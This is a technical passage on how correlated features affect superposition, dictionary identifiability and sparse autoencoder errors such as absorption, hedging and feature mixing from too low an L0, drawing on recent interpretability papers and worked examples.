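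This distinction affects how many features we count. The months could be twelve presence-coding features, or the time of year could be a single angle stored as two value-coding features. Both would produce a circle in two dimensions, but only the first would be superposition. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches which features fire together.

That check has to include more than the months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They show that if this frequency depends only on the time between two months, the leading components of the statistics are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year. Keeping these two components places the months on a circle.

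They then removed all the statistics on how often months occur with one another, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still showed the circle. Other seasonal words had preserved it, because "ski" occurs more often with winter months and "beach" with summer months. Adding back a handful of highly seasonal words recovered the order of the months, but adding number words did not. A circle can therefore come from correlations even if the months never appear together, and someone who tested only pairs of months might wrongly conclude that the features are value-coding.

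*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this argument to other symmetries. For example, it uses the argument to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

### When correlations change after training

Constructive interference relies on features continuing to occur together as they did in training. The linear two-feature code has an error of 1 − r, where r is the correlation in the current data, even if it was different in training. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0 and the code stays the same, the variance explained falls from 95% to 50%. Training a new decoder can't fix this, because the layer never stored the difference between the features.

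In other cases the layer keeps the features distinct, but the readout relies on a correlation from the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this using synthetic features with known directions. In a small example, feature 2 appears with feature 1 in some training inputs and with feature 3 in others, but features 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. A readout for feature 1 can do well in training by partly tracking feature 2, and then fail on the new combination.

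Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods for deciding whether one feature's value was above 0.5. A sparse decoder that knew the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the necessary information. For up to 500 features, a linear probe was only 83% accurate, while a sparse decoder that had to learn the directions was 92% accurate. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe. The researchers couldn't run the same test on natural language because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

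Some evidence suggests that overlap causes errors on particular combinations in real language models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions where the model could answer each step separately. They measured the overlap between the two steps' representations, using activations from each step on its own, and used it to predict whether the model would fail on the combined question.

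In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, accuracy fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. The correlation for individual questions is probably weaker, because averaging within groups removes much of the noise. The relationship was similar in two other models. Overlap between a fact and a language also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in that language. Lu and colleagues measured whole activations, so another property of the questions could explain both the overlap and the failures. Even so, the errors were concentrated in predictable combinations, which an overall accuracy score wouldn't show.

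### What capacity means for correlated features

"Capacity" often means the number of features a layer can hold, which depends on how accurately a decoder must recover them. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that when a layer's width m is much larger than the number of active features k, this number is exponential in m/k, and the error criterion and the offset change the exponent. For units that detect whether several given features are all active, a poor choice of offset reduces the number from d to about d^¼, for example from a million features to about 32.

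A different measure assigns a share of the layer to each feature. The *per-feature capacity* is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², with the sum over all features, including i.

A feature's capacity equals 1 if its direction wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, and falls as overlap increases. Two features that share one dimension equally have a capacity of ½ each, and five features arranged in a regular pentagon have ⅖ each. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found that the total was close to m across 3,200 toy models, so training used nearly all of the available capacity.

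According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and others used a simplified model with independent features in 2022 to show when sharing dimensions in this way is optimal. The result depends on a feature's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of its distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. Sharing can be optimal only when the kurtosis is above 3. A 0/1 feature meets this condition if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs.

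Per-feature capacity doesn't measure whether overlap is harmful. Its formula squares the inner products, so two features get the same capacity whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Both features have a capacity of ½ in every case in the first table, although the variance explained ranges from −1% to 100%.

Average error can be equally misleading. Suppose ten features with equal variance have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and a layer stores only their sum in one dimension. A linear readout explains 91% of each feature's variance, so all ten count as recovered at a threshold of 0.9. But each has a per-feature capacity of only 0.1, and when a single feature fires, it can't be identified from the stored sum. If the features became independent with the same variances, the same readout would explain only 10% of each feature's variance.

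Worst-case separability depends on which inputs the layer must separate. If two features have the same unit-length direction, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 0 in the layer, while (1, 1) and (0, 0) are at distance 2. If the directions are opposite, the distances are swapped. If they are perpendicular, both pairs are at distance 1.41, but the features use two dimensions instead of one.

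A capacity estimate for correlated features should therefore state the decoder, the tolerance and the data used. It also needs a separate test on inputs where one feature fires without its usual partners. These inputs may have to be collected deliberately. If two features are each active on 10% of inputs and have a correlation of 0.9, a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain only about 18 where exactly one of them fires.

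## Checking whether the feature directions can be identified at all

Even when a layer keeps correlated features fully separate, it may be impossible to find their directions from the activations alone. W is *identifiable* if, under the model's assumptions, it is the only dictionary that fits the data, apart from reordering and rescaling its directions. Those two changes leave every activation the same if the feature values change to match, for example if a feature's values are halved when its direction is doubled in length.

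### Why co-occurrence matters more when W is unknown

When W is known, a decoder can process each input separately. It can read the values of two features with perpendicular directions exactly, even if the features always fire together.

When W is unknown, inputs on which only features 1 and 2 are active determine at most the plane containing w₁ and w₂, not the two directions themselves. To find w₁, we need other inputs, such as some on which features 1 and 3 are active. These span a second plane, which normally meets the first in a single line along w₁. We can therefore identify individual directions only because features are active in different combinations on different inputs.

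### The singleton intersection property

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, turn this idea into a condition on supports. A set of supports has the *singleton intersection property* if, for each feature, the supports that contain it have no other feature in common.

Their theorem needs more than this property. It assumes that every support has k features and that every feature belongs to the same number of supports, r. It compares W with a rival dictionary of d′ directions that also explains every input using at most k active entries. The other conditions are:

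- W never sends a nonzero vector to zero if all the vector's nonzero entries lie within the union of two supports from the set.
- For each support, the data include more than (k − 1) times "d′ choose k" inputs, with values varied enough that any k of these inputs are linearly independent.

The rival must then have at least d directions. If it has exactly d, they are the true ones up to order and scale. If it has d′ > d directions and d′(r − 1) < dr, they include at least d − (r − 1)(d′ − d) of the true ones. If the noise is small, the error in each recovered direction is at most proportional to it.

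The argument is simplest without noise. Each support has so many inputs that at least k of them must have the same rival support. Those k inputs span the subspace of the true support, so the rival support spans it too. If we count each rival direction once for every matched support it belongs to, the total is dr. If d′(r − 1) < dr, some rival direction must therefore belong to at least r of the matched subspaces. Each feature is in exactly r supports, so any r supports that share a feature must be all the supports that contain it. By the singleton intersection property they share nothing else, so the rival direction must be parallel to that feature's direction. Removing this rival direction and repeating the count identifies the other feature directions.

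The theorem's sample size is far beyond any real dataset, at about 8 × 10⁶² inputs per support when 20 of 10,000 features are active. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in simulations with few supports, a small fraction of that number was usually enough. The number of supports can also be small. If k = √d, we can arrange the features in a square grid and use its rows and columns as supports. Each row meets each column in exactly one feature, so 10,000 features need only 200 supports of 100 features each.

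The grid example shows that features can fire in whole groups and still be identifiable, as long as each feature belongs to at least two groups that share nothing else. The 2,500 separate groups of four in the earlier examples don't meet this requirement. If each group is always fully active or fully inactive, the data can determine at most each group's four-dimensional subspace, not the four directions inside it.

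### Three small cases

Four features with supports {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1} have the singleton intersection property. Feature 1 is the only feature shared by {1,2} and {4,1}, and the same holds for each of the other three features and its two supports. However, the union of {1,2} and {3,4} contains all four features, so the theorem requires four independent directions and the layer has no superposition.

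In Garfinkle and Hillar's example, six features form a cycle in which only neighbours fire together, and their directions fit into five dimensions. The first five directions are perpendicular, and the sixth is parallel to w₁ + w₃ + w₅. Some pairs of supports are impossible to tell apart, because a combination of features 1 and 3 can produce the same activation as a combination of features 5 and 6. But the theorem still applies, because restricting the supports to neighbours rules out the combinations that would cause this confusion, such as features 1 and 3. With 16 suitable inputs for each of the six supports, no other dictionary of six directions fits.

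In the second case, features 1 and 2 always fire together, so every support that contains one contains the other, and the property fails. In the third case, a child feature never fires without its parent, so every support that contains the child also contains the parent. The property fails again, even if the parent often fires alone.

Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient, so failing one of them doesn't by itself make the directions ambiguous. For that we need to build a rival dictionary. Suppose feature i never fires without feature j. For any number a,

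fᵢwᵢ + fⱼwⱼ = fᵢ(wᵢ + awⱼ) + (fⱼ − afᵢ)wⱼ.

We can therefore replace wᵢ with wᵢ + awⱼ and fⱼ with fⱼ − afᵢ without changing any activation. The new representation never needs more active entries, because feature j was already active whenever feature i was. Requiring nonnegative feature values doesn't rule it out either, since fⱼ − afᵢ stays nonnegative when a is negative.

If two features always fire together, any two linearly independent combinations of w₁ and w₂ fit the data exactly, with the same number of active entries on typical inputs. A method with a different criterion might still find the true pair. For example, independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and it can succeed if the two features' values are independent and not Gaussian.

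The parent and child are a worse case, because the rival dictionary can be sparser than the true one. Suppose both features are either 0 or 1 and a = 1. When both are active, fⱼ − fᵢ is zero, so the activation needs only one active entry, in the direction "parent plus child", instead of two. If the parent is active on 10% of inputs and the child on 4%, the true dictionary uses an average of 0.14 active entries per input for these features, and the rival uses 0.10. A method that looks for the sparsest explanation should therefore select the wrong dictionary, in which the entry for "dog" is active only for dogs that aren't spaniels. Trained autoencoders also make this error, which is known as absorption.

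### When the child sometimes fires alone

Real co-occurrence usually has exceptions. Their effect depends on how the values behave when both features are active.

If the two values vary independently, both dictionaries need two entries when parent and child are active together. When the child is active alone, the true dictionary needs one entry and the rival needs two, a positive one for "parent plus child" and a negative one for the parent. A single example of the child active alone therefore makes the true dictionary sparser on average, though the difference is tiny when such examples are rare.

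Suppose both features are 0 or 1, and let q be the fraction of the child's occurrences in which the parent is absent. On inputs with the child, the true dictionary uses 2 − q entries on average and the rival uses 1 + q, so the rival is sparser whenever q is below 1/2. A few inputs with the child but not the parent would therefore not be enough to make the true dictionary the sparsest in a large dataset.

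### A threshold for co-occurrence

A condition that allows some co-occurrence would be more useful for real data. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, measure co-occurrence by

ρ₂ = the largest value, over all pairs of different features i and j, of the share of feature i's inputs on which feature j is also active.

For "spaniel" and "dog" this share is 1, because every input that contains a spaniel contains a dog. The share of dog inputs that contain a spaniel is much smaller, but ρ₂ uses the larger of the two.

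Their identifiability theorem requires ρ₂ to be well below 1/√d. The paper writes this as 1/√n because it uses n for the number of features and d for the dimension. The number of active features must also stay bounded as d grows, a feature's average value when active must not be close to zero, and different directions must be nearly perpendicular. Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and fit the same data nearly agree, up to order, scale and *feature splitting*, in which several directions in one dictionary combine into one direction in the other.

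The proof starts by averaging all the activations on which feature i is active. In this average, wᵢ has a substantial weight and every other direction has a weight of at most ρ₂. The squared weights of the other directions therefore add up to less than dρ₂². This is negligible when ρ₂ is far below 1/√d, so the average points almost exactly along wᵢ. This fails when the features form a hierarchy. The average over all inputs with a spaniel contains the full "dog" direction, so it points along "parent plus child", the rival direction from before.

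The theorem compares W only with other dictionaries that satisfy the same conditions, and sometimes the true dictionary doesn't satisfy them. Suppose two features each take the value 0 or 1 and always fire together. The true dictionary has ρ₂ = 1, but a dictionary that merges the two into one direction can meet every condition. We would then conclude from the theorem that the merged direction is the identified feature. This may be the right answer for someone who only wants the smallest set of directions that describes the data, but it is wrong for someone who wants to know which properties the network represents separately.

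In language, the condition on ρ₂ is hard to meet even when features fire independently, because the share of feature i's inputs that contain feature j is then just feature j's firing rate. In a dictionary of a million features, every feature would have to be active on well under 0.1% of inputs. If firing rates are inversely proportional to rank and an average of ten features are active per input, about 700 features exceed 0.1%. A few very common features could in principle be easy to handle separately, but the theorem as stated does not allow them.

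Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active features per input. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.946 with it. Recovery fell sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√d, which is 0.0625 for 256 features, and the cluster of latents that closely matched true features disappeared at this threshold. Uniformly random supports of this size have an expected overlap of about 0.008 for each pair, so the usual synthetic benchmarks are well below the threshold. The experiment supports the threshold's location at d = 256, but it didn't vary d and so doesn't test the predicted fall in the threshold as d grows.

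A second theorem shows that training can find the directions. The training method, *bias adaptation*, adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent fires at a chosen rate. For a simplified version with fixed offsets, Chen and colleagues prove that every feature ends up with a latent pointing almost exactly along it. Beyond the earlier conditions, the proof assumes that the directions are random and that features fire at similar rates. Because it also treats latents as learning independently, it requires about a million latents per feature when three equally strong features are active and each latent fires on 1% of inputs. In practice latents tend to learn different features, and simulations succeeded with three or fewer latents per feature.

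### Independence in earlier dictionary-learning theory

Older theorems usually avoid the problem by assuming that features fire nearly independently. As Chen and colleagues note, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) use a model in which each coefficient is chosen to be zero or nonzero at random, independently of the others. With enough data, each feature then appears on many inputs without any given partner, so no feature depends on another the way a child feature depends on its parent.

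Later work weakened this assumption but did not remove it. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) allow supports that are not independent, but they limit how much more often a small set of features can fire together than independence would predict. If a child feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, and only when its parent is active, and the parent is active on 1%, the two fire together 100 times more often than independent features would. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2015) instead bound a joint moment of each pair of feature values. If all features have the same firing rate and the same magnitude when active, this limits the same conditional share that Chen and colleagues use. None of these conditions permits a strict hierarchy.

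### Autoencoders that reach zero loss with the wrong directions

The rival solutions described so far depend on features firing together, but an autoencoder whose training loss measures only reconstruction can have a wrong solution even when features never do.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores four features that point east, west, north and south. An autoencoder with four latents pointing northeast, northwest, southeast and southwest reconstructs every activation perfectly. For an activation of length 1 pointing east, the northeast and southeast latents each take the value 0.71, and their contributions add up to the original vector. Each latent is 45° from the nearest true feature direction.

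*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows a learned solution of this kind, with four true directions, rotated latents and a loss near zero. It also shows that if only one feature is active at a time, the loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder reproduces each feature direction on its own. When there are more latents than features, many encoders and decoders can meet this condition, including some that recover no true feature.

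The example with four directions contradicts a uniqueness theorem in Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. The theorem covers autoencoders whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder, without offsets or a sparsity penalty, and assumes that features are independent and identically distributed. According to the theorem, the true directions are the only optimum in the limit of extreme sparsity if there are as many latents as features and no two directions have a positive inner product. The four compass directions satisfy these assumptions, but the rotated latents also have zero loss.

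A related theorem shows that the true directions are an optimum in this limit. When a single feature is active, only its own latent responds, so the autoencoder recovers both the feature's direction and its value. But this argument also requires the inner products between different features' directions to be zero or negative, because two features with similar directions activate each other's latents.

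Cui and colleagues find that, at ordinary sparsity, an autoencoder can have the right directions and still give the features wrong values. In one example, one feature has its own dimension and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The autoencoder turns true values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. It still reconstructs the activation exactly, because the layer stores only the difference between the two opposed features. The paper also claims that the autoencoder is optimal when the directions form a regular polygon, but this claim is false. With three directions at 120° and two features active at value 1, the transposed encoder reproduces only half of the activation. If such inputs occur, slightly larger weights would lower the average error.

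A sparsity penalty rules out the rotated solution for the compass directions, because that solution uses two latents where one is enough. When features co-occur, the same penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. The table compares the number of active latents and the sum of their values (the usual penalty) for three rival dictionaries that also reconstruct the data exactly. The feature directions in the last two rows are perpendicular.

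| Input | Rival directions | Active latents (true, rival) | Sum of values (true, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compass feature with value 1 | All four rotated by 45° | 1, 2 | 1, 1.41 |
| Two features that always fire together, both with value 1 | 2w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + 2w₂, rescaled to length one | 2, 2 | 2, 1.49 |
| Parent and child, both with value 1 | Parent, and parent plus child rescaled to length one | 2, 1 | 2, 1.41 |

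The alternative in the second row needs no negative values as long as neither feature is ever more than twice as strong as the other. Its penalty is then about 25% lower than that of the true directions on every input. If the two strengths can instead vary freely down to zero, the true directions are best for an autoencoder with only two latents for the pair. Adding a third latent along w₁ + w₂ lowers the penalty, so the penalty would favor learning the combination in a wider autoencoder.

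### How much the negative results say about training

Training may not reach a wrong solution even when one exists. Tang and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active on 1% of inputs. A TopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents recovered 84.9% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU recovered none, and their best match for each feature had an average similarity of only 0.205. Both kinds can represent wrong solutions, so how an autoencoder enforces sparsity seems to greatly affect how many features it recovers.

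Training can also stop at a suboptimal solution. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, one latent fires for two perpendicular features and a second latent never fires. Adjusting the encoder or the decoder alone, without changing which features activate which latent, gives no improvement. Tang and colleagues prove that many such solutions exist, and that a hierarchy among the features causes some of them to show absorption.

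This analysis is of little use for studying co-occurrence, however, because it replaces the true loss with a sum over inputs on which exactly one feature is active. A child feature that never fires without its parent is never the only active feature, so the sum omits it. The approximation also needs very sparse data. If each feature is active on a fraction 1/d of inputs, so that an average of one feature is active per input, the bound on the approximation error is as large as the largest possible reconstruction error.

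Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring*, which holds some latents close to directions that the researcher already knows. On the synthetic benchmark, anchoring raised the TopK autoencoder's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. For image embeddings, where the true directions are unknown, they used the average embedding of each image class as an anchor. Such an average includes whatever usually occurs with the class, so an anchor for a dog breed would also contain the general "dog" direction and keep the ambiguity that anchoring is meant to remove.

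### Looking for co-occurrence in learned latents

A wrong dictionary can have less co-occurrence than the true one, so the feature directions may not be identifiable even if pairs of latents in a trained autoencoder rarely fire together. In the example with a parent and child that are either 0 or 1, the wrong dictionary's latents never fire on the same input. When two such features always fire together, a single latent can replace them, and the pair no longer appears in the co-occurrence statistics.

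It is safer to measure co-occurrence with labels that don't come from the autoencoder, such as the words in a text or the objects in an image. For each suspicious pair, we need to know how often each feature occurs without the other. If inputs with only one of the two features are possible but rare, a researcher can collect more of them and give them extra weight in training.

In a strict hierarchy, no input has the child feature without its parent, since every spaniel is a dog. The activations on natural inputs then fit both a pure "spaniel" direction and a combined "dog plus spaniel" direction, and only further assumptions or another kind of access could favour one of them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Liu that recovers directions inside a function by choosing its inputs and observing noisy outputs. The analogous experiment in a network would add each candidate direction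 to the activations and compare the effects on later layers. If those layers use "spaniel" separately from "dog", adding the pure "spaniel" direction should change only what depends on the breed.

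## Setting the width and sparsity of an autoencoder when features are correlated

Even when the data determine the feature directions, an autoencoder may learn different ones. When features are correlated, unsuitable choices of width (the number of latents), L0 and loss cause three errors: absorption, hedging and the mixing that comes from too low an L0. Fixing one error can make another worse.

### Absorption

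In absorption, an autoencoder learns the "parent plus child" direction described above instead of the child's own. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this error in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the training loss. Their parent and child features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ and values of 0 or 1, and the child never fires without the parent. They consider autoencoders with the following directions, where δ is between 0 and 1.

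| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Child | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

At δ = 0 both latents are correct, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. If only the parent is active, its latent is 1 and the child's is 0. If both are active, the parent latent is 1 − δ and the child latent is 1, so the decoder returns (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but when both are active the latents sum to 2 − δ, which falls as δ increases. Gradient descent can therefore move from the correct solution to full absorption without the loss rising.

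In this proof, the child's decoder direction becomes longer than 1, which alone lowers the penalty. If we keep its length at 1, the sum becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still decreases as δ increases, so the conclusion holds.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, still on 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was active, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The autoencoder still learned the other two features perfectly.

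Absorption can also be partial. When the child fired without the parent in 5% of the child's occurrences, the parent latent still fired when both were active, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Varying the parent's strength also led to partial absorption. With the child active, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent had its usual strength, and not at all when the parent had three quarters of that strength. A single combined direction can't represent changes in the parent's relative strength, so the parent latent fires weakly to correct for them.

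Autoencoders without a sparsity penalty can show absorption too. A *BatchTopK* autoencoder keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so that k are active per input on average. Chanin and colleagues trained one with k = 2 on 12 features, including a parent active on 40% of inputs and a child active on 60% of those, and found clear absorption. Giving each true feature its own latent would take 2.14 active latents per input on average, but absorption reduces this to 1.90, which is within the limit of 2. The experiment therefore doesn't separate absorption from the effects of setting L0 too low.

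### Absorption in a spelling task

To find absorption in a language model, researchers need a feature whose correct values they already know. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for that model. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and looked for latents with directions similar to the probe's.

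One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it catches), was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

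Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant. So the model was using the "starts with S" information that this latent carried.

The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if the main latents for its letter are all off and the latent with by far the largest effect on the model's answer is at least slightly aligned with the probe. Rates were higher in wider autoencoders and in those with lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

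The metric probably underestimates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the spelling information to a later position in the text. First letters are unusual features, so these rates may not apply to other features.

The clearest sign of absorption is a group of inputs on which a probe detects the feature but the feature's latent is off. Another sign is that the parent latent's encoder direction has a negative component along the child's direction, while its decoder direction does not. Looking only at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly would miss absorption, because the latent is off on the affected inputs.

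Using the same directions for the encoder and decoder can prevent absorption, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). With a plain ReLU, a parent latent that writes w₁ must also read along w₁, so it can't switch off just because the child is active. With TopK, absorption can still occur. If only one latent can be active, an autoencoder with directions w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 reconstructs both "parent" and "parent plus child" perfectly, but the parent latent is off in the second case. Sharing directions also prevents the encoder from using separate readout vectors to reduce interference.

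### Commonly composed features

*Feature composition* requires only that two features sometimes fire together, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply the other, at least most of the time. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

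Suppose every image shows one shape, with one of three colours and one of three outlines, and all six feature directions are perpendicular. An autoencoder with one latent per feature needs six latents, and each image activates two of them, with values that sum to 2. If each latent instead represents a combination of colour and outline, the autoencoder needs nine latents, but each image activates only one, with a value of 1.41. Composition therefore lowers both L0 and the usual penalty on the sum of the values, even if colour and outline are independent, but it uses more latents.

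The saving from each composed latent is proportional to how often its features are active together. If red is active on 2% of inputs and triangle on 1%, and the two are independent, both are active on 0.02%. If half of all triangles are red instead, both are active on 0.5%, and a "red triangle" latent saves 25 times as much. An autoencoder with spare latents would therefore benefit most from composing the features that co-occur most often.

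This helps explain why a wider autoencoder doesn't always learn new features. Bussmann and colleagues cite a study by Leask and others in which only about a third of the latents in an autoencoder of twice the size represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to the smaller autoencoder's, but more sparsely. Training a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions can reveal some latents that combine several concepts. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work that split an "Einstein" latent this way into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

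### Hedging

An autoencoder with too few latents has a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when one of two correlated features has no latent of its own, the second feature's latent includes some of the first feature's direction. Reconstruction error causes this even without a sparsity penalty.

To see why, suppose a single latent reads f₁ perfectly, and w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular. Let the decoder write w₁ + sw₂ for each unit of the latent and add a constant tw₂. The remaining error is

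(f₂ − sf₁ − t)w₂.

Choosing s and t to minimize its average square is an ordinary linear regression of f₂ on f₁. The best s is the covariance of the features divided by the variance of f₁. For features that are either 0 or 1, this is

s = P(f₂ active when f₁ is active) − P(f₂ active when f₁ is inactive).

The right answer, s = 0, is best only if the features are uncorrelated. Positive correlation adds some of w₂ to the latent's direction, and negative correlation subtracts some.

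We can also find the best direction when the encoder and decoder share it and there are no offsets. The latent then projects h onto a unit vector cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · w₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the features' rates, with p₁ larger than p₂, and let p₁₂ be the rate at which both are active. The error is smallest when

tan 2θ = 2p₁₂ / (p₁ − p₂).

If a parent is active alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on another 10%, the best direction is about 17° from the parent's, and using it instead of the parent's direction lowers the squared error from 0.10 to 0.07. If the parent is active alone on 10% and with its child on 30%, the angle is about 40° and the error falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found the minimum between the parent's direction and the sum of the parent's and child's directions, with or without a sparsity penalty.

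They also trained autoencoders with one latent on two perpendicular features. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second was active with it. The table compares their results with the regression formula.

| Rate of f₂ with f₁ | Rate of f₂ without f₁ | Predicted s | Direction learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | w₁ |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2 | w₁ plus about ¼ of w₂ |
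| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | w₁ plus some w₂ if the penalty is weak |
| 10% | 20% | −0.1 | w₁ minus some w₂ |

In the first row, the latent's direction was right, but the decoder's offset learned the second feature's average contribution, 0.2w₂. In the third row, a stronger penalty removed the mixing, because adding w₂ to the encoder direction makes the latent also fire when only the second feature is active, which increases the penalty. The penalty can't remove the mixing for a strict hierarchy, where the child never fires alone, or for negative correlation, where the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often.

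When two features were merely correlated, positively or negatively, an autoencoder with two latents recovered both exactly, even with a weak sparsity penalty. When the features formed a strict hierarchy, adding the second latent replaced hedging with absorption. Widening the autoencoder therefore fixes hedging, but the learned dictionary may still be wrong.

### Hedging in language models

We don't know which features in a language model lack a latent, so Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents contained directions that now have their own latents, the old latents should lose those directions. The *hedging degree* measures how far the old decoder directions move within the space spanned by the new latents, compared with a random space of the same dimension.

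In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but every autoencoder showed some. Layer and L0 affected hedging less than width did. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than those trained with the usual sparsity penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features.

One case study added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Hedging predicts this pattern for a general feature and a more specific one.

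Widening the autoencoder until adding latents barely changes the existing ones reduces hedging. This takes more computation, because the autoencoder is larger and has to be trained repeatedly, and it makes more latents available for absorption and composition. It is also unlikely to eliminate hedging, because even very wide autoencoders appear to miss some of a language model's features.

### Too few active latents

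An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still mix features together if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

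A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another started at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away. Its latents for the other four features gained a positive component of the first feature's direction but none of each other's. When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative instead. Uncorrelated features did not mix. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger or the L0 fell further. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

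Mixing occurs because it lets the reconstruction include part of an active feature whose latent is off. Suppose latent i fires, and feature j is active but its latent is off because of the limit. Adding a small amount ε of wⱼ to latent i's direction then reduces the squared error by about 2εfᵢfⱼ. On inputs where latent j also fires, or where feature j is inactive, it changes the error only by order ε². The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training moves away from it.

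The proof doesn't explain all of the experimental results. It assumes an autoencoder without offsets, and since feature values are positive, it implies positive mixing even between uncorrelated or negatively correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their argument covers negative mixing, but that claim depends on their experiments. The autoencoders they trained do have offsets, which can represent the average contribution of the missing features, as in hedging. The rest of that contribution then depends on correlation, which can be positive or negative.

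In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, setting the autoencoder's L0 to 5 caused mixing in every latent. Setting it to 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse on a plot of reconstruction error against L0, which researchers often use to compare autoencoders.

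The starting L0 also matters. Lowering L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features. Raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong, even though the final L0 was correct.

### Choosing L0

Mixing the same feature into many latents makes their directions more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training autoencoders with a range of L0 values and calculating the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In the experiment with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and still roughly lowest there when they made the features overlap by reducing the dimensions to 40.

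They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As L0 fell below about 200, the average similarity rose sharply. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using a few latents for each, was best near the same L0. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which suggests that many mix features.

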